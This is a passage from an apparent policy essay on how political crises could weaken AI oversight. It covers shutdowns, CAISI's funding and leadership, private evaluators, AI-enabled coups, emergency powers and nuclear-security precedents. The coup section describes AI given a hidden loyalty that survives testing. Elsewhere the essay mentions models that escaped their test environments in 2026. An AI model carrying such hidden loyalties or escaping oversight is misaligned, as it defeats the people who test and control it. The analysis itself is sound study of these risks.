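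Leadership also affects how well an agency works. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career officials, using grades that the Bush administration's budget office gave to about 600 programmes. Programmes under appointees received lower management grades. The appointees were on average better educated and had more varied careers, but they knew less about the agency and left sooner. They may not have caused the lower grades, since presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble. A partisan director also makes test results easier to dismiss, since the president's opponents may suspect that a finding against one company's AI model is a favour to a rival.

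### What developers are willing to share

Most of what governments know about unreleased models comes from the companies that build them. A company has less reason to be frank with an oversight agency if it expects the agency to disappear within a year, leak the company's secrets or use them against it. The agency would then receive models later, have less time to test them and hear about fewer accidents.

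American aviation had this problem in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but it could also punish them. It soon concluded that pilots would be more candid with another organization, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and began removing names from them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since submitted more than two million reports.

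Fear of a government can also make companies disclose more, as OpenAI did in June 2026 after seeing what had happened to a competitor. So a politicised agency could lead companies to disclose either more or less. A company will probably try to please a government it expects to last, but it can wait if the government looks likely to fall.

### Courts and legislatures

An agency's powers come from laws passed by Congress. Sarah Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) found that Congress deadlocked more often when the parties were further apart. Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the important issues before each Congress since the 1940s, then counted how many ended without legislation. Deadlock was worst in 2011 and 2012, when Congress failed to act on almost three-quarters of that Congress's issues.

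When Congress is deadlocked, presidents govern by executive order, which the next president can cancel. Joe Biden's order on AI safety lasted from October 2023 until Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the transition to advanced AI could go wrong, says that Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. It warns that they could become unable to restrain an executive that works at the speed of AI. They may also be too slow to give an honest regulator the authority it needs. A lawsuit over a single order can last longer than the useful life of the model it concerns.

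### How the agencies fared in 2025 and 2026

The British AI Security Institute has come through one change of government well. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it in 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI. The safety documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute can't order a company to do anything, but it has close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services.

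The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but in 2025 it had only about 125 staff to cover the whole AI Act. Its main weakness is its distance from the leading developers, most of which are American. The complaint that Europe learned of OpenAI's escaped models from a blog post suggests that legal powers alone do not ensure that the office gets information early.

CAISI has had the hardest time. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assisting industry with voluntary standards. The mandate includes no power to demand a model or stop its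 release. The center's longer name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026. Two-thirds came from Congress and the rest from a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks on its own, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to it.

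The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut the total for NIST, its parent agency, by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. This counts against the idea that a government short of money cuts AI oversight first. But Congress sets the budget, and Transformer reported in July that a House spending ceiling limited the increase to $20 million. On 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* stated that none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

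CAISI also had three leaders in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in open conflict. Fall resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head while still running the rest of NIST (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).

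The centre's findings have become harder to see. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (Budd 2026). In August a Democratic congressman asked why CAISI no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). Some findings are still public, since NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in mid-June.

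A quarrel with one company, rival groups in the White House and a preference for secrecy are enough to explain CAISI's troubles. Unrest played no part, so the case doesn't show that instability weakens oversight. But a handful of officials can sideline an agency of this size in a few months of ordinary politics, so it would have little protection in a more serious disruption.

The shutdown of October and November 2025 gives more direct evidence about one route. It began with an ordinary funding dispute, but a legislature in crisis would produce the same effects. NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees at work (Friedman 2025, *Shutdown plans*). According to Biometric Update, it suspended its evaluations of face-recognition software for the whole shutdown and neither processed new submissions nor answered questions. Companies submit their systems for those tests voluntarily, much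 as developers do with CAISI. Even the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons sent 1,400 people home (AIP 2025).

The administration also used the shutdown to dismiss between 440 and 600 people at the Commerce Department, but a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) found that fewer than 40 of them worked at NIST, none in AI programmes. But the cuts included staff at the office that enforces export controls, among them people who answered companies' questions about the rules. During the shutdown, a technology executive told GovCIO Media & Research that agency heads would miss deadlines for AI work because they lacked staff. That was a forecast, and it is hard to tell which late reports would have been late without the shutdown.

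### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, calling for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) was to design the scheme, using classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones it covers. The order does not define "covered frontier model" or provide new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

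The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, reached a similar view in June.

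The legal basis is unclear because the president can ask companies for almost anything but needs a law to compel them. Writing about the June order, Just Security argued that a mandatory permit scheme would require either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one, and that courts would otherwise quickly block it. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to govern what leaves the country. A company could go to court over whether that statute also lets the government control what Americans use at home.

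The government finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, said on the legal site Lawfare that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may see it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does prevent this, the British institute could lose its early access to American models. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

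Government pressure led two leading developers to hold back powerful models within a month, one because of export controls and the other at the government's request. But a request works only while companies fear the administration, and a court might overturn the export controls. A president who had just lost Congress or was disputing an election result would find it harder to frighten companies, and a successor could end the scheme with a signature. An agency with a clear statute and its own budget would lose less power when the president became weak.

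### A dangerous test result during a shutdown

Suppose that a shutdown like the one in 2025 begins on 1 October. On 10 October a private evaluator emails CAISI about an unreleased American model. In the evaluator's tests, people with no laboratory training used the model to complete most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. The developer disputes the result and plans to release the model on 25 October.

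| Who must act | What they must do | Position during the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The official who receives the email | Read it and see that it is urgent | Probably at home, and not allowed to work |
| CAISI's biology testers | Repeat the test | Need a recall to work, and can't sign ordinary new contracts |
| The acting head of CAISI | Brief the Commerce Secretary and the White House | At work, but also running NIST |
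| The export-control office | Draft an order | At work, with fewer people |
| The developer | Delay the release | Free to refuse a request, though not a lawful order |
| The courts | Hear any challenge | Open, but after about three weeks short of money |

Action is most likely to stop at the first row, because a shutdown interferes more with discovering a danger than with responding to a known one. Federal law lets employees work during a shutdown in emergencies that threaten life or property, and a virus would surely qualify. During the shutdown of 2018–19, for example, the Food and Drug Administration stopped routine food inspections and then recalled unpaid inspectors for the riskiest foods. But an agency can't recall staff for an emergency that nobody has noticed. The exception does not cover regular work whose interruption poses no immediate danger, and testing looks like regular work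 until it finds something alarming.

If the email does reach the acting head, the testers can come back within a day, but they may still lack a laboratory or enough computing power. In an October 2025 letter to its staff, the Department of Commerce (2025) allowed new spending only for closing down and for exempt activities, so a lawyer would have to agree that the test was exempt. The NSA would probably still be at work, since the government exempts most national security staff. But the NSA's scheme selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous in biology and mediocre at hacking.

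The Commerce Department would keep most of its power to act during a shutdown. Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025) reported that enforcement of export controls would continue even though 81% of the department's employees were being furloughed. So if the warning reached the Commerce Secretary by 20 October, the department could do what it did to Anthropic in June. If the warning didn't reach the Secretary, the developer could release the model on the 25th without breaking any federal rule on testing. The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day review offered under the executive order.

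The last two steps are weak even when the government is open, because CAISI can't give orders and the legal basis for stopping a domestic release is doubtful. A 43-day shutdown adds delay, but a dangerous result arriving at a random time that year would have only about a 12% chance of falling within it. Losing half the biology team would be worse, because it would slow the response all year.

### Whether private evaluators could fill the gap

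Private evaluators, as well as governments, now see unreleased models, and they don't close when Congress fails to pass a budget. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

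These arrangements have already produced public criticism of a developer based on internal data, which CAISI has not. In November METR estimated from such data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Public criticism of this kind is part of a regulator's job. METR also has no reason to fear a new president, and it can hire without asking Congress.

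But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders still can't check METR's conclusion, and no public authority can review the evidence and decide whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR's position also differs from that of bank examiners. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their reports go to an authority that can restrict its business.

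The authority behind a private inspector can matter a great deal, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a reform they tested with the state regulator on a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The auditors became more honest after a public body, whose penalties the factories had reason to fear, took away the factories' choice of auditor. The comparison with AI evaluators is inexact,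 because they may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and they can depend on a developer for access without taking its money.

Private evaluators also can't force an unwilling company to give them access. The developers that invite METR are probably not the ones that most need watching, and in a severe recession a struggling company might end its agreement to save time or avoid bad news. After AI models escaped from their test environments in 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) responded that voluntary company reports were insufficient. It wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents and to give officials the power to investigate them.

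In the virus case, the evaluator found the danger before the shutdown could interfere with its work, and it could warn the developer. If the developer went ahead anyway, the evaluator could go to the press, provided its contract allowed this, but it could not publish the details without helping someone make the virus. Its remaining leverage would be public alarm, which is harder to raise when the news is already full of bank failures and riots.

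## How governments in crisis could make AI more dangerous

Even an AI oversight agency that keeps its staff, money and access to developers takes orders from the government, and a crisis may change what the government wants from AI. Ministers desperate for growth may see safety tests as an obstacle. A president who no longer trusts the army may prefer machines to soldiers. Oversight could then fail because leaders want it to, even if inspectors do their jobs well.

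### Relaxed rules and hurried deployment

Safety rules cost money straight away, whereas the disasters they prevent may be years off, so a government that expects to fall soon has less reason to keep them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing would delay a profitable model by six months and prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. If it skipped the testing, a government with four secure years left would face about a 0.4% chance of the disaster happening while it was in office. A government with six months left would face only a 0.05% chance, and the delay would use up all the time it had to show voters some growth. This assumes that ministers care only about their own time in office, which is untrue of many of them.

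A government that fears for its security has a similar motive to hurry. Ukraine has fought with drones that steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Few countries at peace would have accepted such weapons so quickly.

Governments have relaxed other safety rules in hard times. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit the American economy, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would not normally punish companies if the virus kept them from monitoring their pollution. State agencies followed with more than 3,000 waivers, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. It also describes a study that found a 14% rise in particulate pollution in counties with six or more facilities that have to report toxic emissions. But some companies couldn't send people out to take samples, and the administration had been cutting environmental rules since well before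 the pandemic, so the recession may explain only part of this.

The evidence from China is weaker. Zhang et al. (2022) note in *Is the environment a victim of the economic downturn?* that environmental rules there became laxer as growth fell from 14.2% in 2007 to 6.6% in 2018, but they call this evidence anecdotal. China also cut its air pollution sharply in the second half of that period.

Emma Aisbett of the Australian National University and her colleagues found that members of the World Trade Organization bend food-safety and biosecurity standards to help industries threatened by imports, according to ANU's *Health and environmental protections at risk during COVID-19*. This supports the idea that governments use safety rules as economic policy. But an industry losing to imports usually wants stricter rules, which keep foreign food out, while an AI company that wants to release a model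 sooner wants looser ones. Whether a slump weakens or strengthens a rule may depend on what the struggling industry asks for.

Europe has delayed part of its AI law without any crisis. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the AI Act's obligations. Its stated reasons were to prevent legal uncertainty and support companies (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes that officials spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" but considers the changes more cosmetic than real. The AI Office still received its powers over the most capable models in August. If worries about competitiveness can delay AI rules in calm times, a recession could probably delay them further, but the case also shows that stability alone does not protect them.

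A government in crisis may also be unable to afford to speed up AI development by subsidising data centres or buying much AI for its army and civil service. This would slow a state-funded programme far more than it would slow American developers, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. And if voters blame AI for the crisis, a government that relaxes AI rules could lose more support than it gains from economic growth.

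### Replacing people who could refuse an order

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent special forces to shut down the National Assembly. He had put men from his old high school in key posts in the army, the police and the intelligence service, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025). But he still needed the people under them to carry out his orders. According to The Washington Times (2024), General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, later said he had refused to issue live ammunition and had told his soldiers not to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. The 190 lawmakers who got in voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it six hours after declaring it.

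Kwak was answering questions from opposition politicians, so he had good reason to stress his disobedience. GIGA gives most of the credit to the opposition and the crowds that blocked the soldiers, and notes that other units obeyed and occupied the election commission's offices. Even so, the plan needed many people to obey, and some did not.

Every ruler today, even a dictator, needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs. A leader could then demand AI systems that obey him alone, which is easiest to justify when he is legally the commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could instead give its models a hidden loyalty to him that survives testing.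 Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone else.

According to the report, a crisis would probably make it easier to deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Under threat of war, an army might deploy AI before anyone had decided how it should respond to illegal orders from the president. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because a small force can be enough. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

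Research on coups gives some idea of when people attempt them. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, assume that plotters weigh up their chances. If p is the probability of success, B the benefit of succeeding and C the (negative) payoff of failing, plotters act when

pB + (1 − p)C

is greater than the value of leaving things as they are. Suppose that B is 10, C is −20 and the status quo is worth 0. A coup is then worth attempting only if p is above two-thirds. If p starts at 40%, and unrest and loyal AI would each add 15 percentage points, neither is enough by itself, but together they raise p to 70% and the plotters act. A leader who expects to lose office and go to prison needs much less encouragement. If the status quo is worth −8 to him, he will act on any chance above 40%.

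Plotters have to believe that the public and the elite will accept the new rulers, so p is higher when the existing government has weak legitimacy or when unrest makes it look likely to fall.

Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions to see which results held up when the other variables were changed. Slow growth, earlier coups and other political instability, such as strikes and government crises, were reliably linked to coups, but democracy and average income were not.

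*Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund study (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga et al., 2024), is more reassuring about rich democracies. It found that about 92% of the 491 coups and coup attempts since 1950 took place in autocracies. Economic and political shocks raised the risk, but had little effect in countries with strong institutions and little poverty. The two studies may be compatible, because wealth and democracy could protect a country by preventing the slow growth and earlier coups that Gassebner and colleagues count as separate factors. Neither study establishes cause and effect, and both count only attempts to remove a leader, so they leave out leaders like Yoon, who use illegal means to extend their own power.

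Political scientists call what Yoon did a self-coup. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups, and most failures came when military and party elites deserted the leader. Since self-coups already succeed so often, AI that reliably obeyed the leader could raise the success rate only a little. It would probably have a larger effect on leaders who don't attempt one now because they expect people to refuse, but those leaders can't be counted from a list of attempts. Chin and Wright think self-coups are unusual in long-established democracies, though their list includes Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election.

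The argument about AI is weakest on how a leader in trouble would get such systems installed. Armies do not yet have robots that can replace most soldiers, and an unpopular leader would have to push them past the generals and officials whose jobs they would take. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, the president who forces loyal AI on the civil service is popular. An insecure leader also has reason to distrust AI, because its makers might have given it a hidden loyalty to themselves. AI could also refuse orders. If developers train it to follow the law, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, a president might find it harder to intimidate than a conscript.

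### Emergency powers

Most constitutions let the government act first in an emergency and answer to parliament later. A government could use these powers to take over data centres, order an AI developer to work for the army, or forbid the developer to publish test results. A few officials would then control the most capable AI, and they might not give it back when the emergency ended, because a powerful model, unlike a curfew, would still be useful to them.

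*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if the chance of erosion were normally 4% a year, it would be 7% under an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59%, so the estimate depends on the details of the analysis. That version also noted that emergencies may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble. Leaders who already want to weaken parliament may declare more emergencies, in which case emergencies and erosion would occur together even if emergency powers did no harm.

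The pandemic gave this suspicion some support. Verfassungsblog (2020) reported that governments whose constitutions gave them more extra power in an emergency declared one sooner and with far fewer confirmed cases. Leaders also frequently keep emergency measures after the situation improves, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed Viktor Orbán to rule by decree with no time limit. It withdrew those powers in June, but his government later declared further emergencies, including one in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

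South Korea is a counterexample. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove President Yoon from office (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*), and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026, according to Just Security. Neither parliament nor the courts could end the country's previous period of martial law, which lasted from 1979 to 1981, when South Korea was a dictatorship.

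Emergency powers can also outlast an emergency without anyone seizing power. When the American law on export controls expired in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force. That emergency remained their legal basis for 17 years, until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The Commerce Department used the same system of controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Emergency control over AI could become permanent in the same way, because Congress finds it easier to leave an arrangement alone than to agree on a replacement.

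Some emergency powers would make AI safer. If a model turned out to be dangerous and no ordinary law covered it, an emergency order might be the only quick way to stop its release. Limits on formal emergencies would also miss much of the danger. Chin and Wright found that only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involved an emergency declaration. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

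### Agreements with an unstable government

Suppose that Norland, the calmer of the two imaginary countries, offers Westmark a five-year treaty. Under the treaty, neither country would train a model above a certain size, and each would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Westmark's ministers sincerely want the treaty, but each year there is a 20% chance that their government falls and, if it does, a 50% chance that its successor cancels the treaty. The treaty therefore has a 10% chance of ending each year and a 59% chance of lasting all five, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the yearly chance of cancellation were 2%, the treaty would have a 90% chance of lasting. Norland may decide that a 59% chance is not worth holding back its own companies. Proposals to pace AI development by international agreement all depend on promises like these, which later governments would have to keep.

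American promises to other countries are fragile even in ordinary times. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents often settle for agreements that their successors can cancel. While Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Turmoil would make American promises more fragile. A president struggling to stay in power would find it hard to win over two-thirds of the Senate, and opponents could easily portray letting foreign inspectors into American data centres as a surrender.

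Leaders in trouble at home sometimes concede more abroad. Taylor Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China offered compromises in 17 of them. It was most willing to compromise when its leaders faced threats at home, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959 and the aftermath of the Tiananmen protests of 1989, because they wanted their neighbours' cooperation more than the land. The historian Jeremi Suri similarly argues in *Power and Protest* (2003) that the superpowers sought calmer relations around 1970 partly because the protests of the late 1960s had shaken their leaders.

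Leaders may find AI harder to give up than disputed territory, particularly if they are counting on it to revive the economy. Secret model training is also harder to detect than a moved border post. But Fravel's findings suggest that a government under pressure may be eager to sign an agreement, even if its partners doubt that it can keep it.

### Wars to distract the public

Leaders in trouble at home might also start a conflict abroad to rally the public behind them. If leaders often do this, unrest in a leading AI country could turn technological rivalry into war and end any cooperation on safety. The most familiar example of a diversionary war is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, when the ruling junta faced protests and a failing economy.

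Most statistical studies have found little support for the idea that leaders use force abroad to distract from trouble at home. *The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents* (Meernik and Waterman, 1996) found almost no connection between conditions at home and presidents' use of force. *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (Leeds and Davis, 1997) found no consistent link between trouble at home and aggression abroad in 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) even found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose.

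Some evidence does support the theory that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home. Jaroslav Tir's *Territorial Diversion* (2010) found support for it in disputes over territory, which arouse more public feeling than most disputes. But in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Fravel re-examined Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and concluded that the dispute over the islands explained it better than domestic unrest did.

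The weak results have at least two possible explanations. Other countries may notice that a leader is desperate and avoid giving him an excuse to fight. Leaders may also hold back because losing a war can bring down a weak government, as happened to Argentina's junta after its defeat in the Falklands.

A troubled country's rivals may be the greater danger. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers purged the army. Iraq invaded the following year, expecting a quick victory over a weakened neighbour, but the war lasted eight years. Turmoil in a country with very capable AI could similarly tempt a rival to attack. It could also frighten rivals if they couldn't tell who controlled the country's most powerful systems.

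### AI progress and nuclear war

Rapid AI progress could raise the risk of nuclear war even between stable countries. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states fight even though war destroys things they could have divided between them. One reason is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Another is that states hide or exaggerate their military strength, so both sides can expect to win.

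If one country's AI did decades of weapons research in a year, its rival might expect to be defenceless soon. The leading country could promise restraint, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. The danger would be greatest if AI made it possible to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might consider using its weapons first. It would also have to guess how soon that loss would come, because much of the research would be secret.

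A crisis at home would make a peaceful settlement between rival countries harder to reach. The leading country could offer its rival a share of AI's benefits and some control over the technology, but an unstable government can't guarantee that its successor will keep sharing. The government's leaders would be assessing weapons that did not exist a year earlier while also dealing with strikes or a disputed election. Their opponents might call any compromise a betrayal.

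Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but that uncertainty is a reason for concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, and that AI is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The average of the two possible results, 5% and 0.05%, is about 2.5%, or five times the original risk.

The argument depends on a country gaining military power faster than any has before, so there is very little direct evidence for it. In one mildly reassuring precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but the United States let the test go ahead. A government afraid of a rival's AI could also try to sabotage the rival's data centres long before it considered using nuclear weapons, although the rival might retaliate and the conflict could escalate.

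AI might eventually make war less likely by helping inspectors verify arms agreements without exposing military secrets, or by finding terms that both sides prefer to fighting. But rivals would need time to trust these tools, and the most dangerous years could come before they do.

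## What happened to dangerous technologies in past political crises

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what happens when a government becomes unstable while holding a technology that could kill millions of people. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) collected case studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan, four of the nine states they count as having built nuclear weapons (they leave out Israel). Each went through political crises that cast doubt on its control of the weapons. None of these crises led to an unauthorised nuclear explosion.

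### Soviet warheads

A special directorate of the Soviet Defence Ministry kept the country's nuclear warheads and released them to missile and bomber crews only on orders from Moscow. In January 1990, during an uprising in Soviet Azerbaijan, a crowd blocked the runway of an airfield near Baku just as bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons out. The crews heard that armed men were coming in trucks. Their commander fired his aircraft's cannon into the concrete and moved the line of fire towards the crowd until it scattered, and the planes took off. Nikolai Sokov's chapter on the Soviet Union relies on an anonymous participant for this account, and a second source confirmed only the outline, so we can't tell how close anyone came to capturing the weapons. But the scare led Moscow to bring its smaller nuclear weapons home from almost all the outlying republics by early 1991, so Armenia and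 Azerbaijan, which were soon at war with each other, inherited none.

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday. They cut off his communications and took away the portable console from which he could authorise a nuclear launch, and he did not get it back for about 73 hours. On the first morning they put nuclear forces on alert. The head of the air force opposed the coup, but a navigator at a base near Khabarovsk later wrote on a blog that crews there loaded nuclear weapons onto their aircraft, which he could not remember happening before. The coup failed after three days, and accounts differ on how much the plotters could have done. Tertrais writes that the chiefs of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters out of the command system, whereas Sokov thinks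 the alert order bypassed those chiefs.

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus still had nuclear weapons on their territory. For some months officers could choose which government to obey, and in May 1992 those at two storage sites in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new state. This gave Ukraine physical possession of some warheads, though not the codes to arm them. Its leaders had considered keeping the weapons, but their military experts advised that the country could not afford to maintain an arsenal, and the United States pressed hard for it to give them up. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996.

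There is no good evidence that a warhead went missing, but for years nobody could be sure. In the hurry to withdraw the weapons, the army sent them to whichever depot was close or had room, and it kept poor records. Nobody compared the records with the weapons until 1996, when Alexander Lebed, the head of Russia's Security Council, ordered a check. Lebed then caused alarm by saying that his commission had found only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The head of the commission announced in 2004 that it had finally matched the records to the weapons.

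### Unpaid guards and stolen uranium

Controls on uranium and plutonium failed more often than controls on warheads. The Soviet system relied on closed towns, secret police and paper records, and was designed to stop foreign spies. Workers had little reason to steal, because there were no private buyers in the country and hardly anyone could travel abroad. After 1991 Russians could travel and trade, and inflation destroyed the value of their wages and savings.

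Leonid Smirnov worked at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. In 1992, when inflation reached an estimated 2,200%, he read in the press that weapons-grade uranium was worth a lot of money. Over five months he took home about 1.5 kg of it, 50 to 70 grams at a time. Nobody noticed, because the plant's accounts allowed for small losses during production and its gates had no radiation detectors. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. Police found it by luck that October, when he met three friends at the railway station just as officers were arresting them for something else.

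In *Beyond Crises*, a chapter of the same volume, Bunn lists the later thefts and losses that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The table shows the largest of these and the Podolsk case.

| Seized | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| March 1994 | St Petersburg | 3.0 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| August 1994 | Munich airport | 0.4 kg of mixed plutonium and uranium oxide |
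| December 1994 | Prague | 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| June 1995 | Moscow | 1.7 kg of highly enriched uranium |

The agency's list runs from 1993 to 2007, but about 96% of the highly enriched uranium on it, by weight, was found in the first three years. The uranium in the table totals about 9 kg, and the Moscow uranium was far below weapons grade. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated in the mid-1990s that the former Soviet Union had about 1,200 tonnes of weapon-usable material, so the known thefts took a tiny share of it.

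These figures include only material that somebody found. Sokov suspects that uranium seized in Georgia in 2006 was a sample from a much larger batch that a thief had hidden years earlier. In 2011 Moldova arrested six people who had 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium and said they could get nine kilograms. Material stolen during a short crisis can therefore remain dangerous long after the state has recovered.

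The people who guarded and handled Russia's nuclear material were poor for most of the 1990s. In 1994, workers in the closed nuclear cities had gone four months without pay, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites*. PBS described guards who would not patrol because they had no winter uniforms, and alarm systems that had no power because the site had not paid its electricity bill. In November 1998, a few months after Russia's financial crash, 3,000 workers at one of the country's main weapons laboratories held a one-day strike. They complained of "constant undernourishment", according to a memo by Bunn.

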